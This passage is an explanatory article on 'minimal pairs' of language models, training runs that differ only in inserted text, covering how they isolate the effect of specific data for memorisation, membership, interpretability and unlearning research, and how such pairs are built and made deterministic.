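# Paired training runs that differ only in inserted text: how they isolate the effect of specific data and test interpretability and unlearning

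## What is a minimal pair of models, and what question does it answer?

A minimal pair of models is two language models whose training differs only in a small, known piece of text. Researchers start both models from the same weights, train them on the same corpus in the same order with the same settings, and add extra text, called the insertion, to only one of the two runs. The model trained on the insertion is the treated model, and the other is the control model. If everything else matched, the insertion caused any later difference between the two models.

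Such pairs are particularly useful in two research fields, mechanistic interpretability and machine unlearning. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations in its weights and internal activations. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) defines machine unlearning as erasing harmful knowledge or behaviours from a model while preserving its other capabilities, without full retraining. With an ordinary model, researchers in both fields don't know what effect any given stretch of training text had, so they have little to check a method's results against.

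### How pretraining works

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, adjusts the weights to improve the model's next-token predictions on a very large body of text.

The training runs in *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) are small enough to serve as an example. The model is GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the corpus is about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, split into rows of 1,024 tokens. At each step, the training program takes a batch of 256 rows, scores the model's prediction of every token in them, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The program goes through the corpus exactly once, in 9,536 steps.

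The score is the loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. Speck and Shepard's finished models had a loss of roughly 3.2 nats per token on text kept out of training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 25 for the right token. Log-likelihood is the same quantity with the sign flipped, so higher is better. Many effects in this field are hundredths of a nat. A gain of 0.02 nats per token means the probability of the right token rose by about 2% of its former value.

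The size of each change to the weights depends on the learning rate, which follows a schedule over the run. Speck and Shepard raised it over the first 200 steps (the warmup) to a peak of 0.0006, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. The same text can therefore change the weights more at one point in training than at another.

The main random elements of a training run are the initial weights and the data order, which is the exact sequence of batches. The program draws both from a pseudo-random number generator. The seed is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed gives the same initial weights and data order. If the software is also deterministic, no randomness remains, and "a run is a pure function of (seed, condition)", as Speck and Shepard write. The condition is the text, if any, that they inserted.

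### The counterfactual effect

Write M(s, D) for the model that results from training with seed s on corpus D, and M(s, D + I) for the model from the same seed and the same corpus with the insertion I in place. Let f be any measurement that turns a model into a number, such as its loss on a passage or its accuracy on a quiz. The counterfactual effect of I on f is

f(M(s, D + I)) − f(M(s, D))

This subtraction measures how differently a trained model would behave if the inserted text had not been in its training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) use it with a document's mean log-likelihood per token as f, and call the result the document's gain. If the treated model scores a document at −2.50 and the control model at −2.52, the gain is +0.02 nats per token. An insertion can have a clear effect on one measurement and no detectable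 effect on another, so "the effect of the text" means little unless the measurement is specified.

Subtracting one run's results from the other's isolates the effect of the inserted text only if the two runs have the same architecture, tokenizer, initial weights, batch size, learning-rate schedule, number of steps and data order outside the insertion. Ideally, they also use hardware that does its arithmetic identically. The inserted text usually replaces other text, because rows have a fixed length and both runs take the same number of steps. Speck and Shepard overwrote a whole 1,024-token row to place a 194-token passage, so the training data for their treated and control models differs by the full row. Banaei and colleagues replaced 24,081 of about 12.2 million chunks of training text. Because the Allen Institute for AI had trained their control model earlier, they also can't rule out small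 differences in how the two runs were executed.

After the insertion, the two models have different weights, so identical later batches can change them in different ways. The models are still a matched pair, because the insertion causes this later divergence, which therefore counts as part of its effect.

An older definition measures the same quantity by averaging. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as the expected accuracy on a document over models that trained on it, minus the expected accuracy over models that did not. To estimate this, they trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so for any one document roughly 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not. This averages out random variation, whereas a minimal pair holds it fixed. The method needs 400 training runs, but the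 same models give a figure for every document in the dataset. A minimal pair needs only two runs but gives the effect at a single seed, so Speck and Shepard repeated theirs at eight seeds.

### Why one model is not enough

The news articles that Zhang and colleagues examined include automatically written stock notices. Two of them, one for investors in Digital Realty Trust and one for investors in Abercrombie & Fitch, announce in nearly the same words that new options have begun trading. If a model predicts the Digital Realty notice very well, it may have trained on that notice, or it may have trained only on the Abercrombie notice and others like it, which would leave little to get right beyond the name and the prices. The loss could be equally low in both cases, so we can't tell from the loss which one happened.

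Comparing models trained with and without the Digital Realty notice does separate them. Training on the notice raised the share of its tokens that the models predicted correctly by less than 4 percentage points. For an unusual all-capitals report about the American Jewish Congress, the increase was 65 points.

If a model completes a long random identifier correctly, then it trained on that identifier, and no control model is needed to show this. But novels, news reports and exam questions are partly predictable, so a single model's performance on them combines what it learned from the text with what it could have predicted without training on it.

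Banaei and colleagues measured how much a control model helps identify which documents another model was trained on. They used 4,832 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair for training. When they ranked the documents by the treated model's log-likelihood alone, a document from the training data outranked one from outside it 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After they subtracted the control model's log-likelihood from the treated model's, the figure rose to 77%. The treated model's log-likelihood mostly reflected how hard each document was, which obscured the effect of training.

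Using another public model as the control avoids having to train a second one. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, with GPT-2 as the control for GPT-Neo. They took passages from the Pile, the public text collection used to train the GPT-Neo models, gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights succeeded on 40% of the passages. GPT-2, which is similar in size but was trained on a different web corpus, succeeded on about 6%, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. The sample deliberately favours heavily duplicated passages, so neither figure describes the Pile as a whole. The gap is wide enough to show that GPT-Neo had memorised text and was not merely better at prediction. The comparison is still rough, because both corpora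 are scrapes of the web and GPT-2 may well have trained on some of the same phrases.

The approach did not work when Carlini and colleagues turned to OPT, another public family of models, because too many things differed at once. OPT's developers had trained it on a corpus that overlaps the Pile, with some parts removed, others added and duplicates filtered out. Even the OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million. Carlini and colleagues write that they could not tell whether this was due to careful curation or to small shifts in the data changing what a model memorises.

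In the same paper, they got a clearer answer about curation by comparing models trained with the same recipe. An earlier group had trained models with 1.5 billion weights on a web corpus with and without its duplicates. For sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, the model trained without exact duplicates reproduced 1.2% on average, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on everything. Removing duplicates changes a corpus in many places, so these models are still some way from a minimal pair, but the comparison shows why researchers would want to make the difference in training data even smaller.

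### The borrowed term and its synonyms

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two expressions that differ in one element. "Bat" and "pat" differ in one sound, so that sound must be what distinguishes the two words. The conference abstract of *Hubble* applies the term to models: "Hubble models come as minimal pairs". The standard model is trained on a large English corpus, and the perturbed model is trained in the same way but with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted into the corpus.

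Unlearning researchers use different terms because they start with a model trained on all the data and ask what it would have been without some of it. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, which studies image classifiers, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) refer to the full model and the retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) calls the full model the "original" model.

| Source | Trained on the text in question | Trained without it |
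|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | perturbed | standard |
| Banaei and colleagues | treated | control, or twin |
| Speck and Shepard | injected arm | twin |
| Zhang and colleagues | IN models | OUT models |
| Dolgova and colleagues | full | retrained |
| *Erased, but Not Gone* | original | retrained |

The rows are not all equally strict. Dolgova and colleagues treat the full and the retrained model as separate random draws from the training procedure, and *Erased, but Not Gone* defines the ideal reference as a whole distribution of retrained models. Neither definition requires a shared seed. Deleting data without replacing it also shortens the corpus, so the batches of the two runs would not line up even with the same seed. A full model and a retrained model are therefore a minimal pair only if the experimenters deliberately matched the two runs.

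### Three kinds of pair

The strictest design requires two full pretraining runs for every comparison. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Because they controlled all of training, they could insert text at any stage and keep the insertion to about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

Training two branches from one checkpoint, a saved state of a model partway through training, takes much less compute than two full training runs. Banaei and colleagues started from the checkpoint at which OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had finished 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, and re-ran only the 50-billion-token stage that follows. The institute had already released its own run of that stage, which could serve as the control, so the researchers needed to train only the treated model.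 Such a pair measures only how text affects a model that has already been trained on trillions of tokens, during a stage in which the learning rate falls to zero. It can't show what the same text would have done near the start of training.

The pair that takes the least compute to make is a base model and its fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset, and the base model serves as the control. The comparison is loose because the control gets no further training, so the difference between the two models combines the effect of the new text's content with the effect of more training. The copy also trains only on the inserted text, unless the researchers mix in ordinary text. Wei and colleagues point out that two of the standard benchmarks for unlearning, TOFU (which uses synthetic biographies) and MUSE (news articles and Harry Potter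 fan fiction), both work by fine-tuning. Results on them may not carry over to text that appeared only once or twice among billions of other tokens in training.

### Cause without mechanism

A minimal pair of any kind shows which data caused a difference between the models, but not how. Suppose the treated model can complete an inserted biography and the control model cannot. The insertion caused that difference, but comparing their outputs doesn't show whether the treated model stores the biography in a few neurons of one layer or in small changes spread across all layers.

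Subtracting one model's weights from the other's doesn't isolate the effect of the inserted text either. Speck and Shepard found that their treated and control models ended up far apart in weight space, but the distance differed by no more than 2% between insertions of fluent prose and of random keyboard characters, so the size of the change gave almost no information about its cause.

A minimal pair measures the effect of all the inserted text together. Banaei and colleagues inserted 7,814 documents in a single run and caution that their estimate is not the effect of adding one document with everything else held constant.

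A pair is useful for testing interpretability methods because the researcher knows what text was inserted, how often and when, and has a model trained without it for comparison. Wei and colleagues suggest using their randomly generated biographies this way, to probe whether a model stores such knowledge in particular parameters. Researchers would still need to experiment on the treated model's internals to establish where the knowledge is stored.

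## Why should the two runs share initialisation and data order?

Matching the initial weights and data order reduces noise, so a few runs can measure the effect of the inserted text as precisely as many unmatched ones. Matching isn't needed to correct a bias, because researchers can also measure the effect by averaging unmatched runs over enough seeds, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 400 models. Matching may also leave the two models with the same internal layout, which would let researchers compare them neuron by neuron.

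### The variance of a paired difference

Let A be the treated model's score on some measurement and B the control model's score. Over the random choice of seed,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If both scores have standard deviation σ and their correlation across seeds is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The correlation is high when a seed that produces a good control model also tends to produce a good treated model, and zero when the two runs have unrelated seeds.

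Suppose that changing the seed moves a model's score by a standard deviation of 0.02 nats (an illustrative figure). If the treated and control scores are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02, or about 0.028 nats. If sharing initialisation and data order raises the correlation to 0.9, the standard deviation falls to √0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.009 nats. The number of pairs needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of the difference, which is ten times smaller in the second case. Measuring an effect of 0.01 nats with a standard error of 0.005 would therefore take 32 unmatched pairs but only three or four matched ones.

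The amount of noise to remove depends on the measurement. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They added nine runs to the existing one at each size, changing only the seed, which set both the initial weights and the data order. The ten runs at each size mostly had similar benchmark accuracy but differed in their individual answers. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between the original run and the others settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers.

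Two of the ten runs at the largest size also had spikes in training loss and sudden drops in accuracy partway through. A researcher who used one of those two as an unmatched control would see the treated model do better and might credit the inserted text for the difference.

Older work on image classifiers also found that average scores were stable across runs while individual answers were not. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, changing only the seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but one test image was classified correctly in 36% of the runs. Seed noise is therefore a small problem for a score averaged over thousands of items, but a large one for a score on a single document, which minimal pairs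 are often used to measure.

### Why runs from different initial weights have no common coordinates

The hidden units of a neural network have no natural order. Suppose a layer computes W₂φ(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and φ is a function applied to each hidden unit separately. Swapping two rows of W₁ and the corresponding two columns of W₂ changes the weights but leaves every output the same. A layer with n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings.

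Speck and Shepard give the example of GPT-2's attention heads, the parallel components that carry information between token positions. Reordering the heads, along with the weights applied to their outputs, leaves every prediction unchanged. The version they trained has 12 heads per layer, so the heads alone give each layer about 479 million equivalent arrangements. Some parts of the network also allow rotations. For example, an attention head compares two sets of vectors by taking dot products, which don't change when both sets are rotated together.

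The role each neuron learns depends on the model's random initial weights. If neuron 300 in some layer of one model responds to dates, there is no reason to expect neuron 300 in a differently initialised model to do so. Subtracting the two neurons' weights, or copying an activation from one model into the other, would then compare or mix unrelated things. Two runs with the same initial weights start with identical neurons, and if the runs don't drift too far apart, neuron 300 may still respond to the same thing in both when training ends.

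Speck and Shepard's paired GPT-2 models kept much of their shared layout. The cosine similarity between the internal activations of a treated model and its control was between 0.82 and 0.96 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). Between control models with different seeds, it was within 0.005 of zero. But centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotations, was between 0.88 and 0.99 for these differently seeded controls, depending on the layer. So they had learned nearly the same internal representations in unrelated coordinates. Because a new seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference in coordinates.

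### Subliminal learning as indirect evidence

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, which also seems to depend on common coordinates. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up, the experimenters prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on those numbers, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes shows a preference for cats too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs as long as teacher and student share a base model.

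*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) cites a theoretical explanation that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a related argument about a student that picks up a cat-related trait from numbers its teacher generated. Because the numbers have no meaning connected to cats, the student can pick up the trait only if its internal structures link that trait to the same small shifts in the numbers as the teacher's do. If training on similar data alone doesn't produce such structures, the two networks have to start out very similar.

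*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the transfer of a skill instead of a preference. The teacher was a Qwen model that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy, and the student was a copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter counting improved by about 17 percentage points. A control student, trained with the same prompts, settings and seed but on the base model's answers, did not improve. The skill did not transfer to a student from another model family, Nemotron, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

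But a shared initialisation doesn't seem strictly necessary for transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the initial weights, data order, corpus, size and architecture, and reports that transfer doesn't require any of them to be shared. It used base models, whereas earlier experiments used chat models, which may partly explain the disagreement. Even the positive results are only loosely relevant to minimal pairs, because a teacher and student made from one finished model share all of its pretraining, not just random starting weights.

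### How quickly runs drift apart after a shared start

Before 2025, most of the evidence on whether a shared start keeps two networks close came from image classifiers. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of a network with the same initial weights and trained them on the same images, but in different orders and with different random alterations to the images. They then mixed the two sets of trained weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions and measured the error E of each mixture. The barrier is the highest error along the straight line between the two networks, relative to their average:

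barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. That is a sign of a shared layout, because averaging two networks whose units are in different places would normally ruin both.

Sharing the initial weights kept the copies connected only for the smallest network Frankle and colleagues tested, a LeNet trained on handwritten digits. For all the others, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing. The researchers then trained each network for a while before copying it. On CIFAR-10, copies made after 1.5% of training for one network and 3% for another stayed connected despite their different data orders. Two larger networks, trained on the ImageNet photographs, had to complete 16% and 20% of training before copying. The CIFAR-10 results were the same when the copies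 were given a full-length run from the point of copying, so the later copies did not stay connected because they had less training left in which to separate.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also removed the difference in data order. They copied a network, changed the weights of one copy slightly, and trained both copies on identical batches. This is close to a minimal pair, except that the small known difference is in the weights instead of the text. Changing a single weight at the very start of training produced a large barrier. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point a change had to be about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights to affect the barrier at all. A longer warmup and a wider, shallower network each made early training more stable, but not fully stable, even when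 combined.

Kwok and colleagues also tried reordering the units of one copy to match the other, but this did not lower the barriers. They conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, though they can't exclude that a better matching algorithm would find an alignment. If the copies did learn different functions, realigning a pair after it has diverged won't make a unit-by-unit comparison valid.

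The timing of the insertion matters for a minimal pair. Training is most sensitive in the first few batches, and text inserted there changes far more than one weight. Speck and Shepard inserted their text about 2% of the way through training, and the barrier between treated and control models was only 3% of the barrier between models with different seeds.

Branching from a late checkpoint should be even safer, since Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones. But more pretraining did not always increase stability. On two of their language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers after fine-tuning, and OLMo, an open language model, showed a similar loss of stability on maths problems.

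### What is lost if only one of the two matches

If the two runs share only their initial weights, they begin with common coordinates but may lose them early, as most of Frankle and colleagues' networks did. Step-by-step comparisons also need the same data order. With it, both models predict the same tokens at every step outside the insertion, so researchers can subtract one training-loss curve from the other. Otherwise, most of the gap at any step comes from differences between the batches. A new order also changes which documents a model has seen most recently, and in some software it changes the training sequences themselves. The code behind PolyPythias, for example, shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed puts different documents together.

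If the runs share data order but not initialisation, every document has the same position in both runs, but the models' weights and activations never share a coordinate system. The models also already differ when the inserted text arrives, so even the first measurement after the insertion includes seed noise.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured how much noise each control removes in image generators. They trained the same model repeatedly and varied one source of randomness at a time. Besides initial weights and data order, their models have a third source, the random noise added at every training step. They scored the models by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a large set of generated images is from real ones. The average FID across the fully random runs was 34.74. The last column below is calculated from the paper's standard deviations.

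| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of FID | Variance, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, data order and training noise | 0.438 | 100% |
| Training noise only | 0.336 | 59% |
| Initial weights only | 0.294 | 45% |
| Data order only | 0.221 | 25% |
| Rounding differences in the hardware only | 0.047 | 1% |

By the variance formula, the last column also gives roughly the number of pairs needed, as a share of the number needed with unmatched pairs. Researchers would need about a quarter as many pairs if they matched everything except the data order, and a little under half as many if they matched everything except the initial weights. The three single-source rows add up to more than 100% because the sources interact, so these savings can't be added together. The savings also depend on the insertion itself adding little drift.

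In this experiment the initial weights mattered more than the data order, but that isn't always true. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used variants of the PolyPythias runs that differ in only one of the two, and looked at which subject areas contributed most and least to training at each stage. The pattern was highly consistent across initial weights and possibly a little less so across data orders. Of the older image-classifier studies that Jordan reviews, two found that initial weights matter more and a third found that data order does.

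*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) combined every initialisation seed with every data-order seed, a crossed design that can show how much each seed affects a particular model's results. In that study, the initialisation seed set only the final classification layer, since the rest of the network was already trained. Most researchers building a minimal pair won't have the compute for a crossed design, and fixing both seeds is simpler.

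### When pairing saves little

If changing one weight can make two runs diverge, a matched start may not help much by the end of training. According to Jordan, the older paper *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that flipping even a single bit of the initial weights made two networks' predictions disagree as much as they normally vary between runs. Jordan replicated this but found that it depends on how long the networks train. In the worst case, the correlation ρ falls to zero and the standard deviation in the earlier example rises from 0.009 back to 0.028 nats. The insertion did cause this extra variation, but the variation has little to do with the content of the inserted text.

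Speck and Shepard found that pairing by seed did almost nothing to reduce noise when they compared two inserted passages. Their main measurement was the barrier between each treated model and its control, and they tested whether it was larger for one passage than for the other. They compared the passages within each seed, hoping that seed noise would cancel. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.0277, and it would have been 0.0286 if the two barriers had been independent. They advise using compute for more passages rather than more seeds.

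I think it would be a mistake to read this as evidence against matching a treated model with its control, though.

Each of those barriers came from a matched pair, and the barrier between models with different seeds was about 33 times as large. The distance each treated model had drifted from its control did not correlate.

How much the objection matters depends on what is measured and when. At the step where the text is inserted, pairing works perfectly because the models still have identical weights. Speck and Shepard could detect a difference of 0.000175 nats between two passages at that step, with the same sign for all eight seeds. The objection is strongest for single predictions late in training, such as whether a model answers a particular question correctly, because small disturbances change these measurements most easily.

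Averages over many items are less affected by small differences between runs. In the experiments by Dufour and colleagues, hardware rounding caused runs with identical seeds to end up with weights that differed by 5% to 6% of their norm, yet their FID scores were almost the same. Pairing is also less necessary for averages, and in some comparisons a reference model with a different seed does nearly as well as the matched control. When comparing individual neurons or weights, however, averaging over more seeds can't replace a shared layout, because each seed produces its own.

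Researchers with several matched pairs can check how much sharing a seed improved precision without training more models. Eight seeds give eight matched pairs and 56 mismatched pairs, each combining a treated model with the control from another seed. If the treated-control differences vary as much across the matched pairs as across the mismatched ones, sharing the seed made no difference to precision for that measurement.

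## How is a pair built and checked?

To build a minimal pair, researchers edit a training corpus without changing anything else in it, train on it, and then check whether the two runs otherwise matched. Wei and colleagues, Banaei and colleagues, and Speck and Shepard all followed roughly these steps, but each made different choices that limit what their pairs can show.

### Freezing the token stream

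Training software usually converts documents to tokens, joins them into one stream with an end-of-text marker between neighbours, cuts the stream into fixed-length sequences, and shuffles the sequences into batches. A document can begin in the middle of one sequence and end in another.

Suppose a researcher adds a 194-token passage near the start of a corpus that the software cuts into 1,024-token rows. Every later token moves 194 places along, so about a fifth of the tokens in each later row used to belong to the previous row. The extra text may also add a row, which would change the shuffle, because the same seed generally puts 1,000,001 rows in a completely different order from 1,000,000. The two runs would then have the same initial weights and nearly the same text but almost no batches in common, so the comparison would include all the noise of a new data order.

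Researchers avoid this by fixing the control model's exact sequence of batches before editing it. Wei and colleagues started from the fixed random order that GPT-NeoX, their training library, assigns to the corpus. Banaei and colleagues had to reconstruct an order that the Allen Institute for AI had already used. The institute's training program numbers the 12,570,760 chunks of 4,096 tokens in its data files, shuffles the numbers once using the random seed 42, and reads 512 chunks per update until it has used 12,212,224 of them. The files and the seed are public, so anyone can compute the same order.

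Writing the edited data to new files brought the shuffling problem back, because the program's shuffled order depends on the number of chunks, and it orders 12,212,224 chunks differently from 12,570,760. Banaei and colleagues therefore computed both orders and placed each chunk where the program would read it at the right point in the sequence. The unmodified program could then shuffle the new files and still read the institute's sequence, apart from the planned replacements.

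### Removing copies that the corpus already contains

If a researcher inserts a text once into a corpus that already contains three copies, the treated model trains on it four times and the control model three times. The repetition count is wrong, and the control is no longer a model trained without the text.

Wei and colleagues searched their corpus for the planned insertions with Infini-gram, an index that finds exact matches in very large text collections. For insertions of 11 to 40 tokens, they searched for the whole text. For a longer text of n tokens, they searched for stretches of n/2 tokens, starting a new stretch every n/4 tokens, so that a copy with one altered word would still match. They deleted 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus. When a very short text, such as a test question, had matches, deleting them all risked losing too many documents, so they dropped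 the text from the plan instead.

Deleting a document shifts later tokens, as adding one does, so deletions have to happen before the freeze. Wei and colleagues deleted documents before tokenising and trained both models of each pair on the cleaned corpus.

Banaei and colleagues couldn't delete anything from the corpus because their control model had already trained on it. Instead, they searched 8.3 tebibytes of the institute's released training data for runs of at least 40 words that also occurred in their candidate documents, and discarded 156 candidates. Shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

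Banaei and colleagues also found that some of the chunks they replaced contained earlier versions of Wikipedia pages used in one part of the evaluation, so the control model had trained on text that the treated model never saw. This affected 49 evaluation documents. The overlaps did not consistently favour inserted or held-out documents, so the team regards them as added noise rather than bias.

Speck and Shepard left existing mentions in place to compare a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one. Before training, they counted how often each name appeared in the corpus. Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr in the Beatles, appears four times, including three in one article about him. Gizmo Harrington, a pianist they invented, never appears.

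### Assigning texts and repetition counts

Researchers randomly assign how many times each text is repeated so that the count doesn't depend on the character of the text. If they repeated the most distinctive passages most often, they couldn't tell whether a model remembered those passages because of the repetition or because they were distinctive.

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for smaller datasets. The texts at level 0 never enter training and show how the treated model handles similar text it hasn't seen. For every text at level 256, there were about 2 at level 64, 5 at level 16, 10 each at levels 4 and 1, and 28 at level 0. By these ratios, fewer than 2% of the texts account for about half of the insertions.

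Wei and colleagues chose the number of texts at each repetition level partly for statistical reasons. A model trained on a text only once may or may not show any sign of it, so they aimed for more than 1,000 texts at each of the two lowest levels. Results vary much less among texts repeated 256 times, so fewer texts are needed for an equally precise average.

Banaei and colleagues drew 7,814 documents at random from their matched pairs and inserted a total of 12,414 copies into the training data. They inserted most documents once, but some arXiv papers up to 32 times. They spread the copies evenly over the run, except for the first and last 1%, and never put two copies of a document in the same batch. They then fixed the plan in a manifest, a file that lists every inserted text and its position, so they could later check the data against it.

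Speck and Shepard had only three passages, so they had little to randomise. Instead, they matched the two prose passages on how much each changed the gradient, which is the direction and size of the weight change that a batch calls for. Each passage changed the batch's gradient by about 2.2% of the gradient's length, and the two changes differed in size by 0.14%. A later difference between the models is therefore unlikely to come just from one passage having changed the weights more. Speck and Shepard also recorded their choice of main measurement and comparison in a dated public repository before training the models.

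### Splicing a text in or replacing a sequence

To splice in new text, Wei and colleagues sampled a 2,048-token sequence, picked a gap between two of its documents, and put the text there with end-of-text markers around it. They then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the new text. This moves some of the surrounding text, but only within that sequence. The 818,000 insertions contain 79.9 million tokens, or about 98 tokens each, so a typical insertion pushes out about 5% of the sequence.

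Splicing works only if the inserted text fits inside a sequence. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average copy is about 5,400 tokens long, but each chunk holds only 4,096. They therefore replaced as many consecutive whole chunks as each document needed and filled the space left in the last one with original text. Everything outside the replaced chunks stays in place, but each copy displaces thousands of tokens of unrelated text, which is why the Wikipedia pages are missing from the treated model's data.

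At step 200, Speck and Shepard replaced one row of one batch with a new row that contains their passage, starting at position 400. The other 830 tokens of the new row are the same in every treated run, so the training data of two treated models with the same seed differs only in the passage, while that of a treated model and its control differs in the whole row. Two treated models are therefore a closer pair for questions about the passage itself.

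The two larger studies also placed inserted texts more favourably than ordinary documents. Wei and colleagues never split an insertion across two sequences, whereas the software often splits ordinary documents. Banaei and colleagues started every copy at the beginning of a chunk, which is also where they later started scoring it, and they note that this favours detection. Both pairs may therefore somewhat overestimate how much a model learns from a document packed in the usual way.

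### How small is the difference?

The table compares the size of the edits. The last row is an estimate that assumes random placement.

| | Wei and colleagues, 100 billion tokens | Wei and colleagues, 500 billion tokens | Banaei and colleagues | Speck and Shepard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per sequence | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Sequences per batch | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 | 256 |
| Updates | 48,000 | 238,500 | 23,852 | 9,536 |
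| Edited sequences | 818,000 | 818,000 | 24,081 | 1 |
| Share of sequences | 1.67% | 0.34% | 0.197% | 0.00004% |
| Inserted share of tokens | 0.08% | 0.016% | 0.135% | 0.00004% |
| Batches with an insertion | practically all | about 97% | about 40% | 1 batch |

Which of the two larger studies made the smaller edit depends on whether we count tokens or sequences. Banaei and colleagues inserted a larger share of the tokens than Wei and colleagues did, but in a much smaller share of the sequences, because Banaei's texts are long and fill the chunks they occupy.

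The share of batches that differ between the two runs depends on how many insertions an average batch contains. In the 100-billion-token corpus the average is 17, so the chance of a batch without any is about one in 24 million. In the larger corpus the average is 3.4, and roughly one batch in 30 has none. Banaei and colleagues replaced about one chunk per update on average, but if their 12,414 copies were spread at random, about 60% of the batches would be unchanged. This is because a copy takes up two consecutive chunks on average, and these usually fall in the same batch.

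From update 240, when the first inserted chunk arrives, even the unchanged batches are applied to different weights. A new copy then arrives about every two updates, long before the previous one has had its full effect. In both of the larger pairs, the treated model therefore differs from its control for almost all of training, even though the edits cover less than 0.2% of the tokens.

With so many texts in one run, one insertion could also alter the effect of another. Wei and colleagues trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with insertions from only one area: copyright, privacy or test questions. Each behaved like the model trained with all the insertions when tested on its own area. This is good evidence that the areas barely interfere, but it doesn't rule out interference between texts within an area.

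### Making the two runs deterministic

Two runs on identical data can end with different weights because computers round, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. The 16-bit number format bf16, which all three studies used for at least part of their arithmetic, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs often keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

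The order of additions varies because a GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads. In some operations, each thread adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, and the threads don't always finish in the same order. Some libraries also time several versions of an operation and choose the fastest, which may differ between runs. Training can amplify these tiny differences, as it did in the image generators of Dufour and colleagues.

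PyTorch, the software library behind the GPT-2 and OLMo 2 runs, has settings that remove most of this variation. One makes operations use deterministic algorithms and raises an error if an operation has none. Others stop PyTorch from timing alternative algorithms and fix how Nvidia's matrix library uses its working memory. These settings can slow training, and they don't guarantee the same result on a different GPU model or software version. Researchers also need to keep the number of GPUs and the division of each batch constant, since both determine the order in which the hardware adds numbers. To resume an interrupted run, they have to restore the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data.

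Speck and Shepard had full control over all this, and none of their 32 runs stopped and resumed. Banaei and colleagues didn't, because the Allen Institute had trained their control. It had used 256 GPUs, while they used 16, and their attention code, implementation of the loss and way of dividing the model's state among the GPUs were also different. The two runs would have drifted apart even without inserted text, so Banaei and colleagues can't fully separate this drift from the effect of the insertions when they compare the models on documents that neither saw. They do point out that the largest changes were on arXiv papers, the source of most of the inserted text, a pattern that hardware differences wouldn't explain.

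### Checking the weights

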